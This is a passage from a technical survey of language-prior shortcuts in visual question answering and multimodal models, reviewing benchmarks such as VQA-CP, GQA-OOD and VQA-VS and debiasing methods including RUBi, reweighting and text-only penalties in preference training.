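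To test this explanation, they replaced the region scores with a term that trains the model to give every answer a score of zero, including the right one. This raised UpDn to 48.9% when applied to a fixed 1% of the training data, and to 48.2% when applied to all of it. The second result is especially odd because the extra term should not change the answers of a fully trained model. If an answer is right with probability $t$, the ordinary loss is lowest when the model's score is $t$, and the combined loss is lowest at $t/2$. Halving every score leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged. The gain must therefore come from how the extra term disrupts training, which fits the idea that the model forgets the prior.

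When they answered correctly, models trained on the correct regions were more likely to rely on a relevant region than models trained on the wrong ones. But only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's were properly grounded by the team's measure.

Four years later, Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, replied that faulty image features had spoiled such tests. UpDn receives only features from an object detector, not the photograph. If the detector misses the cow or labels it as a horse, training the model to rely on that region can't teach it to recognize a cow. They checked this on GQA, a dataset with template-based questions and detailed lists of the objects in each image. The features contained everything needed for only about 30% of the training questions. Matching regions by position alone also marked an average of 5.4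 objects per question as relevant, though only 2.6 had the right content.

Reich and Schultz therefore added the missing objects to the training features, corrected the wrong labels, and marked only objects with the right content as relevant. They did not change the test features, but they scored the questions for which those features were complete separately. The table shows how many points each method added to UpDn's accuracy on a GQA test with shifted answer frequencies, compared with a plain UpDn trained on the same features.

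| Method | Usual training, all questions | Usual training, complete features | Corrected training, all questions | Corrected training, complete features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HINT | −1.41 | −1.09 | +1.07 | +1.63 |
| SCR | −0.29 | +0.21 | +1.23 | +1.80 |
| VisFIS | +0.88 | +1.68 | +3.27 | +6.30 |

VisFIS, a newer method that combines several grounding losses, gained the most. When the researchers kept the corrected features but went back to matching by position, its gain on questions with complete features fell from 6.30 to 3.86 points, so pointing at the right objects does matter for this method.

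The reply is weaker for HINT and SCR, which gain less than 2 points even under the best conditions, compared with 8 to 10 points on VQA-CP. The experiment therefore shows that grounding methods can work, but it does not show that grounding produced the earlier gains. Reich and Schultz also found no consistent benefit when they applied their corrections to VQA-HAT questions, though they note that this dataset has far fewer object labels and less explicit questions.

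Their other paper of the same year, *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024), gives more reason to distrust VQA-CP accuracy as a measure of grounding. They tested whether correct answers depended on the relevant objects, using about 15,000 VQA-CP v2 test questions with human attention maps. Plain UpDn gave correct, well-grounded answers to 14% of the questions and correct but poorly grounded answers to 36%. For the pretrained model LXMERT, the figures were 11% and 40%. Most correct answers on this test evidently don't require the model to use the right part of the image.

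### The recommended protocol

Teney and colleagues still consider VQA-CP useful if researchers change how they use it. They recommend the following:

- **Test one model on both distributions.** Hold out 8,000 random questions from the VQA-CP training set and use them to measure in-domain accuracy, with no retraining and no change of settings. *Actively Seeking and Learning from Live Data* (2019) had already held out the same number, which it used to decide when to stop training.
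- **Concentrate on Other questions.** Guessing rarely works on them. Training on these questions alone takes about half the time and usually raises accuracy on them slightly.
- **Check where a gain comes from.** Tune the baseline as carefully as the new method, show that the effect grows with the strength of the debiasing, and average small gains over several random seeds.

Shrestha and colleagues add that papers should also report training accuracy, because a model that really used the image could do well on the test without losing much training accuracy.

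The protocol doesn't specify how to choose the strength of the debiasing. Grand and Belinkov had already found that in-domain validation favors a weak adversary, and the random-image regularizer has the same problem, since its in-domain accuracy is highest at $\lambda = 0$. *X-GGM* (2021) makes the same compromise as Clark and colleagues, choosing its settings on test questions set aside for the purpose. In *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (2022), Si, Meng and colleagues argue instead for choosing settings on in-domain data only, because nobody knows the new distribution in advance in real use.

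One could avoid the problem by deciding beforehand how much in-domain accuracy to give up. With a limit of 2 points on Other questions, the strongest allowed setting of the random-image regularizer among those tested would be $\lambda = 3$. It scores 47.79% on the test, almost the same as the best score, and choosing it requires no test questions.

### What recent papers do

Recent papers have mostly kept the old practices. Three 2025 papers, by Peng and Wei, Xu and colleagues, and Li and colleagues, took their in-domain figures from VQA v2. Peng and Wei also compared values of two settings directly on VQA-CP v2. The table shows how much each method added to UpDn's accuracy on VQA-CP v2, relative to the baseline in the same paper.

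| Method | Overall | Yes/No | Number | Other | Final Yes/No score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and Wei | +21.38 | +45.96 | +42.45 | +2.71 | 89.18 |
| Xu and colleagues | +21.99 | +46.64 | +39.67 | +5.39 | 88.91 |
| Li and colleagues | +20.29 | +46.68 | +30.73 | +5.34 | 89.14 |

Questions in the Other category make up more than half of the test set but contribute only 1.5 to 3 points of each overall gain. The Yes/No scores are also suspiciously high. Plain UpDn gets 79.45% of Yes/No questions right in-domain, where it can use both the image and a helpful prior. The three methods reach about 83% on VQA v2 but 89% on VQA-CP, which is supposed to be harder. A reversed prior would explain the difference, but only an in-domain test of the same trained model could confirm it. Niu and colleagues report such a test for Counterfactual VQA in their supplementary results, and the Yes/No score is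 24 points lower in-domain than on the VQA-CP test set.

It is less clear whether stronger models gain by inverting the answer distribution. When Peng and Wei applied their method to LXMERT, accuracy on Other questions rose from 55.51% to 69.62%, which inverted guessing can't explain. But pretraining complicates the comparison, because Reich and Schultz pretrained LXMERT again for each dataset to keep the training and test distributions separate, while Peng and Wei mention only fine-tuning.

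Some papers treat signs of inversion as evidence of success. *Eliminating the Language Bias for Visual Question Answering with fine-grained Causal Intervention* (2024) compares its model's answer frequencies with those of the test set, and treats a closer match than RUBi's as evidence that the method works. But a model that guesses by inverting the training answer distribution would also come close to the test frequencies on Yes/No questions. The paper checks for over-correction on VQA v2, where over-correction is hardest to detect.

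The random-image regularizer was meant as a warning, but both Xu and colleagues and Li and colleagues list it, with its score of 55.37%, as a rival debiasing method. Li and colleagues also print its VQA v2 results in the columns for VQA-CP v1. *QIRL* introduces a new metric that is even easier to exploit. The model may decline to answer when a question doesn't seem to fit the image, and the metric counts every refusal as correct, so a model that never answered would score 100%.

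Surveys differ in how much of the problem they mention. *Robust Visual Question Answering* (2023) notes that many methods gain out-of-distribution accuracy but lose in-domain accuracy. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) still presents VQA-CP as a controlled test in which drops in performance "directly reveal the extent of shortcut learning". A large drop suggests that a model relied on the answer prior, but a model can also recover accuracy by learning to rely on the opposite prior.

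## Results on other distribution shifts and other shortcuts

A model can score higher on VQA-CP by avoiding the common training answers to each question opening, so gains on it may not carry over to data that shift in another way. From 2020 to 2022, five teams tested question-only methods and related ones on benchmarks with other shifts or shortcuts. Most of the gains shrank to a point or less, and some methods scored well below ordinary training.

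### Rare answers in GQA-OOD

GQA's questions were generated from detailed lists of the objects in each photograph, so the dataset records exactly what each question is about. *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* (Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues, 2020) introduces GQA-OOD, a test built using these records. It keeps GQA's training set and changes only which questions are used for validation and testing.

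They first grouped questions on the same subject, such as the color of roses. To find groups with lopsided answers, they divided the entropy of each group's answer frequencies by the entropy of an even split, and kept groups with a ratio below 0.9. Within each group, the tail consists of answers that occur at most 1.2 times as often as the group's average answer, and the head consists of the rest. Tail accuracy is a model's accuracy on questions whose right answer is in the tail, and head accuracy is its accuracy on the other questions.

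Suppose 100 questions ask about the color of roses, and the answers are 70 "red", 15 "white", 10 "yellow" and 5 "blue". The normalized entropy is 0.66, so the group stays in. Each answer occurs 25 times on average, so the cutoff is 30. "Red" is therefore the head, and the other three colors are the tail.

Inverting the training frequencies is a poor strategy here because the same trained model gets both the head and tail scores. A model that avoids "red" loses accuracy on the head and still has to identify the correct answer among the other colors. The validation set has the same kind of shift, so researchers don't need to choose settings using the test questions.

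The table gives results on the 2,796 test questions, 1,733 in the head and 1,063 in the tail. The bias product is the plain product of experts, and the learned mixin has no entropy penalty because the penalty made its results worse.

| Training | All | Head | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 46.4 | 49.1 | 42.1 |
| + RUBi | 38.8 | 40.8 | 35.7 |
| + learned mixin | 34.5 | 35.9 | 32.2 |
| + bias product | 33.1 | 34.5 | 30.8 |
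| + RUBi, branch kept for testing | 46.7 | 49.4 | 42.1 |

All three methods lowered accuracy on both common and rare answers. The learned mixin narrowed the gap between the two from 7.0 points to 3.7, but only because accuracy fell by 13 points on common answers and 10 on rare ones. On the rarest answers, the debiased models scored about the same as UpDn. Kervadec and colleagues conclude that the methods kept the model from learning frequent patterns without helping it learn rare ones.

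Keeping RUBi's question-only branch at test time brought both scores back to UpDn's level. The main model had apparently relied on the branch for part of the task, including knowledge needed for rare answers.

Two other comparisons suggest different remedies. Training UpDn on GQA's balanced training set instead of the same amount of raw data raised accuracy on the rarest answers from 18.3% to 24.6%, but overall accuracy by only 0.9 points. A model given the true list of objects in each image, instead of an object detector's features, was almost as accurate on rare answers as on common ones. Models may therefore fall back on common answers partly because they can't recognize what is in the image, a problem that a question-only model doesn't fix.

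Han and colleagues later tested General Greedy De-bias on GQA-OOD and retrained UpDn and RUBi for comparison. "Group frequencies" in the table means that the first bias model counts answers within 115 broad question groups.

| Training | All | Head | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 46.93 | 49.41 | 42.73 |
| + RUBi | 45.51 | 47.87 | 41.67 |
| + General Greedy De-bias, question-only branch | 47.87 | 50.19 | 44.25 |
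| + General Greedy De-bias, group frequencies and question-only branch | 49.21 | 52.01 | 44.67 |
| + General Greedy De-bias, no specified bias | 47.50 | 51.10 | 42.06 |

RUBi lost only 1.4 points here, compared with 7.6 in the earlier experiment, although the two UpDn baselines scored within a point of each other. The size of the loss evidently depends on the implementation, but neither team found a gain.

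The best version of General Greedy De-bias beat UpDn by 2.6 points on the head and 1.9 on the tail, so the improvement wasn't specific to rare answers. It was about a tenth of the method's 20-point gain on VQA-CP v2. Han and colleagues explain that the bias models are rarely confident on GQA, so the main model's training hardly changes. That would explain why the method did no harm and helped only a little.

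### Shortcuts that join words and objects

GQA-OOD still defines rarity by the subject of the question. In *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) searched the VQA v2 training set for shortcuts that may also involve the image. They turned each example into an unordered set containing the question words, an object detector's labels for the image, and the answer. They then used a standard data-mining algorithm to find combinations that occurred in about eight or more examples.

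Each combination that includes an answer becomes a rule. One rule predicts "tennis" whenever the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket. It is right for 98% of the 667 training examples it matches and 99% of the 291 validation examples it matches. It fails on "What sport field is in the background?", where the answer is "soccer" even though someone in the photograph has a racket.

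The team discarded rules that were right less than 30% of the time. When two rules had the same conditions but different answers, they kept the more accurate one. They also dropped a rule if a simpler one gave the same answer more reliably. About 1.12 million rules remained. About 90% of these use both words and objects, while some 50,000 use only words and 77,000 use only objects. For 92% of examples, the most reliable matching rule uses both.

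The resulting benchmark, VQA-CounterExamples, divides the VQA v2 validation set into three groups. The counterexamples are the 63,298 questions for which every matching rule gives the wrong answer. Another 147,681 questions are "easy" because at least one matching rule gives the right answer. The remaining 3,375 match no rule. The training data are unchanged, so models trained on VQA v2 can be evaluated without retraining.

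The table gives results for several methods, with VQA-CP v2 scores from separately trained copies for comparison. Learning from Failure trains a deliberately biased model on the full input and gives more weight to the examples on which that model does poorly. The zero-score term pushes every answer's score toward zero, and CSS adds synthetic training examples.

| Model | Overall | Counterexamples | Easy | VQA-CP v2 |
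|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-only | 44.12 | 11.59 | 58.61 | 15.95 |
| UpDn | 63.52 | 33.91 | 76.69 | 39.74 |
| + RUBi | 61.88 | 32.25 | 75.03 | 44.23 |
| + zero-score term | 62.96 | 33.26 | 76.18 | 48.50 |
| + learned mixin and penalty | 61.15 | 34.26 | 73.12 | 52.05 |
| + learned mixin, penalty and CSS | 53.55 | 34.36 | 62.08 | 58.95 |
| + Learning from Failure | 63.57 | 34.27 | 76.60 | 39.49 |
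| + random images | 63.34 | 34.41 | 76.21 | 55.37 |
| ViLBERT (pretrained) | 67.77 | 39.24 | 80.50 | – |

No debiasing method raised UpDn's accuracy on the counterexamples by more than half a point, and RUBi lowered it by 1.66 points. The learned mixin with the penalty gained the equivalent of about 220 correct answers on the counterexamples and lost about 5,300 on the easy questions. ViLBERT, a transformer pretrained on images and captions, scored more than 5 points higher than UpDn on the counterexamples without any debiasing.

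One reason the gains are tiny is that most Yes/No questions are in the easy set. These questions produced much of the improvement on VQA-CP, where reversing the prior raises accuracy. The counterexamples are mostly open-ended, so reversing a preference for "yes" or "no" helps little.

The small gains also depend on the dataset. On VQA v1, the random-image method lowered accuracy on the counterexamples by 0.62 points instead of raising it, and RUBi lowered it by 7.84. The learned mixin with the penalty gained 1.09 points there but lost 5.19 on the easy questions. Only Learning from Failure improved all three scores, by less than half a point each.

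Some of the counterexamples are flawed. In one, the detector had labeled a scooter as a skateboard, so the rule about skateboards should not have applied. Dancette and colleagues checked examples by hand and found that only a minority were ambiguous or wrongly annotated. When they replaced the detector's labels with human annotations, RUBi again lost 1.7 points on the counterexamples and no method gained more than 0.41 points.

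### Why a question-only model can't penalize these rules

A question-only model must give the same prediction for a question whatever the image contains. At best, it learns the average over all the images $v$ that accompany the question $q$:

$$b(a \mid q) = \sum_v P(v \mid q)\,P(a \mid q, v).$$

Suppose 1,000 training questions ask "What sport is this?" and 400 of the photographs contain a racket. The answer is "tennis" for 392 of those 400 and "soccer" for the other 8. Among the remaining 600 photographs, the answer is "tennis" for 18 and "soccer" for 92. The question-only model therefore assigns "tennis" a probability of 41% and "soccer" 10% for every photograph, although "tennis" is correct for 98% of those with a racket.

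In ordinary training, a main model that detects only the racket learns odds of 49 to 1 for "tennis" over "soccer". A product of experts divides these odds by the bias-only model's odds. The question-only model's odds are 4.1 to 1, so the main model is left with odds of 12 to 1 and still answers "tennis" confidently whenever it detects a racket. Only a bias-only model that also received the object labels could bring the odds down to 1 to 1.

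Other ways of using the question-only model have the same limitation. Weighting each example by $1 - b_a$, where $b_a$ is the question-only model's probability for the right answer, reduces the odds from 49 to 1 to about 32 to 1. RUBi applies the same mask to all 1,000 photographs, so the mask can't be stronger when a racket is present. An adversary on the question encoder can hide which sport is most common, but the racket remains in the image features, and the main model can use it with only the words "what sport" from the question.

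The learned mixin is a partial exception because its weight $g$ depends on the image. A weight of about 2.76 on photographs with a racket would turn the question-only model's odds of 4.1 to 1 into 49 to 1 and cancel the rule. But $g$ can only make those odds more or less extreme; it can't change which answer is more likely. If the question-only model gives "baseball" a higher probability than "skateboarding" when the rule predicts "skateboarding", no value of $g$ makes it represent the rule.

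Dancette and colleagues found shortcuts that depend on both the question and the image. One such joint rule predicts "skateboarding" when the question contains "what", "sport" and "this" and the image contains a skateboard. UpDn and ViLBERT gave the rule's answer on all 31 matching validation examples, including 4 for which it was wrong. The question-only model never gave that answer and mostly chose "baseball". The team selected this rule because it agreed closely with the two models, so it doesn't show how often models follow joint rules in general. Some joint rules overlap with the language prior. The question-only model agreed 90% of the time with a rule that predicts "beach" as the place where a picture was taken.

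Giving the bias-only model the objects as well would worsen the loss of useful training examples. A racket is good evidence for tennis, so the main model would learn less from ordinary tennis pictures.

### Nine kinds of shortcut in VQA-VS

Si and colleagues built VQA-VS to test whether a method that reduces one shortcut also reduces others. They pooled the public VQA v2 data and randomly split them into 70% for training, 5% for validation and 25% for an in-domain test set. They then drew nine overlapping out-of-distribution test sets, one for each kind of shortcut, from the in-domain test set.

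The shortcuts combine three elements. The question type is the opening words. The keyword is the word in the rest of the question with the strongest link to the right answer, and the key object is the equivalent among the labeled objects in the image. Si and colleagues measure the link between a word $w$ and an answer $a$ as

$$\log \frac{f(w,a)}{f(w)\,f(a)/K},$$

where $f$ counts examples and $K$ is the size of the dataset. If "banana" occurs in 1,000 of 500,000 questions and "yellow" is the answer to 5,000, chance alone would put them together 10 times. If they occur together 600 times, the score is $\log 60$, or 4.1. The team then grouped questions by each element or combination and selected rare answers in nearly the same way as GQA-OOD.

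The three versions of the learned mixin with the penalty differ in the input to the bias-only model. The table gives UpDn's accuracy and how many points each version adds or subtracts.

| Test | UpDn | Opening words | Whole question | Image only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question type | 32.43 | +0.93 | −1.01 | −0.66 |
| Keyword | 45.10 | −1.13 | +0.13 | −0.75 |
| Keyword pair | 56.06 | −1.30 | +0.51 | −0.44 |
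| Question type + keyword | 55.29 | −2.06 | +0.81 | −0.33 |
| Key object | 33.39 | +0.33 | −1.20 | −0.27 |
| Key object pair | 41.31 | +0.08 | −1.35 | −0.57 |
| Question type + key object | 46.45 | −0.30 | −1.08 | −0.28 |
| Keyword + key object | 54.29 | −3.15 | +0.10 | −0.49 |
| All three elements | 56.92 | −1.95 | +0.45 | −0.05 |
| In-domain | 65.20 | −8.31 | −1.19 | −0.53 |

The version that receives the question's opening words gains on the question-type test and loses on every test that involves a keyword. The version that receives the whole question does the reverse. Each helps a little with roughly the shortcut its bias-only model can represent. The image-only version doesn't help on any test, even those built from objects. The opening-words version's small gain on key objects may be a side effect of overlap, because 79% of the examples in the question-type test are also in the key-object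 test.

Even the gain on question types is small. The same method raised UpDn by more than 10 points on VQA-CP v2, which also shifts the answers to each question type. In VQA-VS, the training data keep their natural frequencies, and a model that avoids the most common answer still has to work out which rare one is right. The method also loses 8 points in-domain, which is a lot compared with the gain.

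RUBi did worse, lowering the accuracy of Cadene and colleagues' baseline network from 27.33% to 21.79% on the question-type test and from 42.65% to 38.73% on average across the nine tests. In the same study, it raised the network's VQA-CP v2 score from 37.23% to 48.08%.

The LPF method also reduces learning from frequent examples, and its gamma setting controls how strongly. Raising gamma from 1 to 5 increased UpDn's VQA-CP v2 score from 52.07% to 55.67% but lowered its VQA-VS average from 45.03% to 43.31%. Plain UpDn averaged 46.80% on VQA-VS. If a higher VQA-CP score reflected better use of the image, the stronger setting should have helped on at least some of the other tests.

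The choice of validation data can determine whether a method appears to work. SSL, which trains on mismatched pairs of questions and images, beat UpDn by 0.24 points on average when Si and colleagues chose the best training epoch using the out-of-distribution tests, but trailed it by 1.18 points when they used in-domain validation data. LXMERT, a pretrained model without any debiasing, beat UpDn on all nine tests, by 6.9 points on average.

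### Several biases at once

The VQA benchmarks don't show exactly which shortcuts a model uses. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, therefore created Biased MNIST, a dataset in which they control every shortcut. Each image is a three-by-three grid with a handwritten digit in one cell. Seven other features are correlated with the digit in training, including its color, its position and the shapes in the other cells. Each feature takes the value associated with the digit 70% of the time in training and a random value in the test.

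The researchers adapted RUBi by giving its branch the value of one named feature, such as the background color, instead of a question. They also tested an adversarial method, Learning Not to Learn (LNL), which uses gradient reversal and an entropy term. LNL's adversary predicts the named feature, whereas a question-only adversary predicts the answer. The ordinary network scored 42.0%, and the other scores depend heavily on which feature the researchers named.

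| Named feature | RUBi | LNL |
|---|---|---|
| Background color | 47.9 | 44.0 |
| Digit color | 24.0 | 40.2 |
| Digit position | 26.6 | 41.4 |
| Distractor shape | 34.5 | 44.1 |
| Distractor color | 49.5 | 38.9 |
| Texture pattern | 43.1 | 41.7 |
| Texture color | 46.8 | 34.3 |
| Average | 38.9 | 40.6 |

On average, all the methods that need a named bias did worse than ordinary training, but Shrestha and colleagues' claim that they did worse doesn't hold for every feature. RUBi beat the ordinary network for four of the seven features, and LNL beat it for two. Shrestha and colleagues chose each method's settings from a single run with distractor shape named, then reused them for the other features. RUBi's 34.5% is therefore its result for the feature it was tuned on, and more tuning might have changed its results for the other six.

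RUBi reduced reliance on the feature given to its branch. The ordinary network was 30 points more accurate when the distractor shape matched the digit than when it didn't. When RUBi's branch was given distractor shape, this gap fell to 6.5 points, but the gap for digit color, which the branch wasn't given, grew from 36 points to 40. Giving the branch digit position lowered RUBi's accuracy by 15 points even though the ordinary network hardly used position, so the branch can reduce accuracy when the network relies little on the feature the branch is given.

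RUBi can work well when the data has only one important bias. In a set of celebrity photographs where few of the blond people are men, giving RUBi the person's gender as an input raised accuracy on blond men from 42.8% to 68.9%. That score varied widely with the mix of examples the researchers used to choose settings. Han and colleagues also found a gain on a simpler digit dataset in which only the background color is biased. When the background color matched the digit in 99% of training images, giving RUBi's branch the background raised accuracy on randomly colored images from 80.1% to 89.7%. Giving the branch the whole image, including the digit, lowered accuracy to 33.5%.

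Naming more bias features lowered accuracy on Biased MNIST. RUBi scored 34.5% with one named feature, 27.9% with two and 11.0% with three, and stayed at about 10%, which is chance, with more. LNL fell to 10.0% with two named features.

RUBi may collapse because its mask can bring the training loss close to zero before the main model has learned anything. If the seven features vary independently, a model that combines them all can predict the digit with about 98% accuracy without using the digit itself. Suppose the main model gives all ten digits a logit of 10, and the mask is 0.95 for the right digit and 0.05 for each of the others. The right digit then has a masked score of 9.5 and the others have 0.5, so the right digit gets a probability of 99.9% and the loss is almost zero. Without the mask, the main model performs at chance.

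On GQA-OOD, the average of head and tail accuracy fell from 44.8% to 5.6% when Shrestha and colleagues gave RUBi's branch a label for the broad question group, such as whether the answer is a color. Han and colleagues got 6.6% when they repeated the experiment. Something similar may have happened here, since such a label would let the mask narrow the candidates to the right kind of answer, leaving the main model little reason to learn which answers are colors. When the label showed only whether each question belonged to the head or the tail, the average was 44.1%.

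## Large multimodal models: estimating bias by withholding the image

Most of the networks in these experiments learned their language prior from the task's own dataset. Large multimodal models such as LLaVA and Qwen-VL instead combine an image encoder with a language model already pretrained on large amounts of text. Before it trains on any images, that language model already tends to answer "yellow" when asked the color of a banana. Researchers can measure this bias by running the same network without the image, so they don't need a separate question-only model.

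### What changes with a pretrained language model

Balancing the answers in a VQA dataset can't remove a prior that comes from pretraining. Priors also differ between models. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) compared six models' answers without images in *Seeing is Believing* and found that agreement fell below 80%. A question-only model trained on one dataset would miss these differences, but the main model's own answers without the image reflect them. Cho and colleagues had a similar aim when they trained GenB to imitate the main model.

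The answers are also free text. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a response $y$ to an instruction $x$ and image $v$ is the product of its tokens' probabilities:

$$\pi(y \mid x, v) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, v, y_{<t}).$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. After "The banana", the word "is" is likely with or without a photograph. The text-only probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ therefore reflects both ordinary grammar and the guess that the banana is yellow, so a method that lowers it may damage both.

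Searches of the literature from 2025 and 2026 found no test of RUBi, or of a question-only adversary with reversed gradients, on a large multimodal model. Neither method transfers easily to these models. RUBi's mask has one value for each answer on a fixed list, and it works as intended only on positive logits. The adversary needs a separate question encoding, but many current models process the question and the image together in the same layers.

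### Text-only gain as a measure of bias

Chen and Li (2026), in *Language Bias in LVLMs*, measure how much training raises the likelihood of a response with the image and without it:

$$R = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x, v)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x, v)}, \qquad B = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{ref}$ is a frozen copy from before this stage of training. They tracked both gains during visual instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow written instructions about images. For LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters, the two curves were nearly identical. Chen and Li conclude that the improvement came from the text, and they define $B$ as the model's language bias.

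This conclusion is too strong. Subtracting the two gains gives

$$R - B = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x, v)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x, v)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)}.$$

Each ratio on the right is how many times likelier the response is with the image than without it. Suppose that before tuning, "The banana is green" has a probability of 0.02 with the photograph and 0.004 without it. After tuning, the probabilities are 0.40 and 0.08. Both gains are 3.0, but the photograph still makes the sentence five times likelier. Equal gains therefore mean that tuning has not increased the image's contribution, though the model may still use the image. Some of the text-only gain is also harmless, because the model mostly produced short descriptive phrases before tuning, and learning to write full sentences raises both likelihoods.

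The evidence from preference training is stronger. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, with the loss

$$L_{DPO} = -\log\sigma(\beta R_w - \beta R_l),$$

where $R_w$ and $R_l$ are the gains with the image for the preferred and rejected responses. Chen and Li trained on RLHF-V, about 5,700 pairs in which people had corrected a model's mistakes. For the preferred responses, the text-only gain exceeded the gain with the image, so the image's contribution to the corrected answers shrank.

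But relying on text is not always a mistake. In *Text Takes Over*, Mullick, Sharma and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets in which a model infers a speaker's intention from text, audio and video. They estimate that more than 90% of examples require the text. "I am sorry" is good evidence of an apology, yet they treat such wording as bias, and their debiasing removes more than 70% of one dataset. A text-only score can't distinguish legitimate evidence from an accidental pattern in the data.

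### Penalizing the text-only gain

For instruction tuning, Chen and Li add a penalty on any change in the text-only likelihood:

$$L = L_{tuning} + \alpha\,|B|, \qquad \alpha = 10^{-5}.$$

The network processes each example with and without the image. The ordinary loss raises the likelihood of the response given the image, while the penalty keeps the text-only likelihood near its starting value. In the banana example, the sentence would ideally have a likelihood of 0.40 with the photograph and still 0.004 without it, so the photograph would make it 100 times more likely instead of five times. Unlike the random-image regularizer, this penalty doesn't reward the model for reversing the prior, because the penalty is lowest when the prior is unchanged.

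The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA improved on 14 of 16 benchmarks, nine of them by less than a point. The largest gain in percentage points was on VizWiz, a set of questions from blind people, where accuracy rose from 50.1% to 54.0%. Starting with a stronger penalty and gradually relaxing it did slightly better on nine of the 16. Grand and Belinkov's adversary needed the opposite schedule on VQA-CP v2, with a delayed start.

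Preference training begins with a model that has already acquired language bias, so Chen and Li use a penalty that pushes the text-only likelihood below its starting point:

$$L_{penalty} = -\log\sigma(-\beta B).$$

They also print this loss as $-\log\sigma(B)$, but that version would reward a text-only gain. The penalty pushes $B$ down with strength $\beta\,\sigma(\beta B)$, which decreases as $B$ falls. With $\beta = 0.1$, the strength is 0.05 at $B = 0$ and 0.012 at $B = -20$.

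The table shows how often responses on the MMHalBench benchmark contained hallucinations, meaning statements that conflict with the image. The second row adds a term that stops the preferred response from becoming less likely, and the third also adds the text-only penalty. VLFeedback is a preference dataset labeled by GPT-4V.

| Training | 7B model, RLHF-V | 13B model, RLHF-V | 7B model, 1,000 VLFeedback pairs | 7B model, 10,000 VLFeedback pairs |
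|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 66% | 53% | 59% | 55% |
| + term for preferred response | 54% | 46% | 56% | 47% |
| + text-only penalty | 43% | 42% | 54% | 46% |

The penalty cut hallucinations by 11 points in the first setting but by only 1 to 4 in the others. It had little effect on general ability, with changes of at most 0.3 points on seven benchmarks scored in percentages.

Chen and Li also had people count errors in the models' descriptions of 100 photographs. Both penalties reduced several kinds of error. DPO alone made the model mention fewer nonexistent objects but increased nearly every other kind of error. Chen and Li take this as a sign that the model was imitating the wording of the preferred responses.

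### Reweighting by a text-only copy

Another approach keeps the text-only model separate and uses it to weight training examples, as Clark and colleagues did with a bias-only model. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, apply this approach to multimodal reward models, which score a model's responses so that developers can train the model on the scores or select its best response. A reward model learns from pairs of responses to the same question and image. If it scores the better response $r_w$ and the worse one $r_l$, its loss is $-\log\sigma(r_w - r_l)$.

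These models can often pick the better response from its wording. One training set, POVID, creates the worse responses by inserting false details into correct ones, and a model can learn to recognize the inserted text without checking the image. Li and colleagues trained InternVL2-8B separately on each of three datasets and tested each trained model on all three. Average accuracy was 91.4% in-domain and 68.1% on the other datasets. Removing the images from both training and testing lowered in-domain accuracy by only 1.2 points. On the other datasets, the reward models' accuracy averaged 39.5 points higher on pairs that a text-only model got right than on pairs it got wrong.

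Their remedy trains two copies of the same model, one with images and one without. If $L$ and $L_t$ are the two copies' losses on a pair, the main copy's loss on that pair has the weight

$$w = \frac{L_t}{L + L_t}.$$

No gradient flows through the weight, and the text-only copy is dropped after training. Unlike Clark and colleagues' simple weight, $1-b_a$, which depends only on the bias-only model's probability for the right answer, the new weight also depends on how well the main model is doing. In the table, "push" is the weight times one minus the main model's probability, which measures how strongly the update acts on the difference between the two scores.

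| Text-only probability of the right choice | Main model's probability | Weight $1-b_a$ | Push | Weight $w$ | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The new weight is highest where the text misleads and the main model has already solved the pair using the image. Where both copies are wrong, the weight is only 0.50, but the pair still produces the largest update. An easily guessed pair keeps half its weight once the main model does equally well on it, so the method discards less training data than the older one.

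Li and colleagues explain the weight in terms of information. If each copy reaches its lowest possible loss, then on average

$$w \approx \frac{1}{2-\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the text-only uncertainty that the image removes. The weight is 1/2 when the image adds nothing and 1 when it settles the question. Weights for individual pairs can fall outside this range, as the second row shows.

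Reweighting raised average accuracy on the other datasets from 68.1% to 78.5% and lowered in-domain accuracy from 91.4% to 90.2%. Smaller versions, with 2 and 4 billion parameters, gained 6.4 and 6.8 points on the other datasets. Reweighting also helped the reward models select better answers. When choosing among 64 responses to each question in MM-Vet, a test of general visual ability, the ordinary reward model trained on RLHF-V lowered the average score from 43.4 to 39.9, while the reweighted one raised it to 44.5.

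### Image-free answers as rejected responses

A model's guesses without the image can also serve as training examples of what to avoid. In *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) mask the image, let LLaVA-1.5 answer from the text, and use its answer as a rejected response. If the image shows a polar bear, for example, the model might guess that the bear is brown. Preference training then makes this answer less likely when the model receives the image. The researchers also create rejected responses by masking the text, to discourage irrelevant description.

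The difficulty is that some image-free guesses are right. If the photograph shows a brown bear, the same guess is correct and training should not punish it. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace the DPO loss on these pairs with

$$L = \frac{1 - s^q}{q},$$

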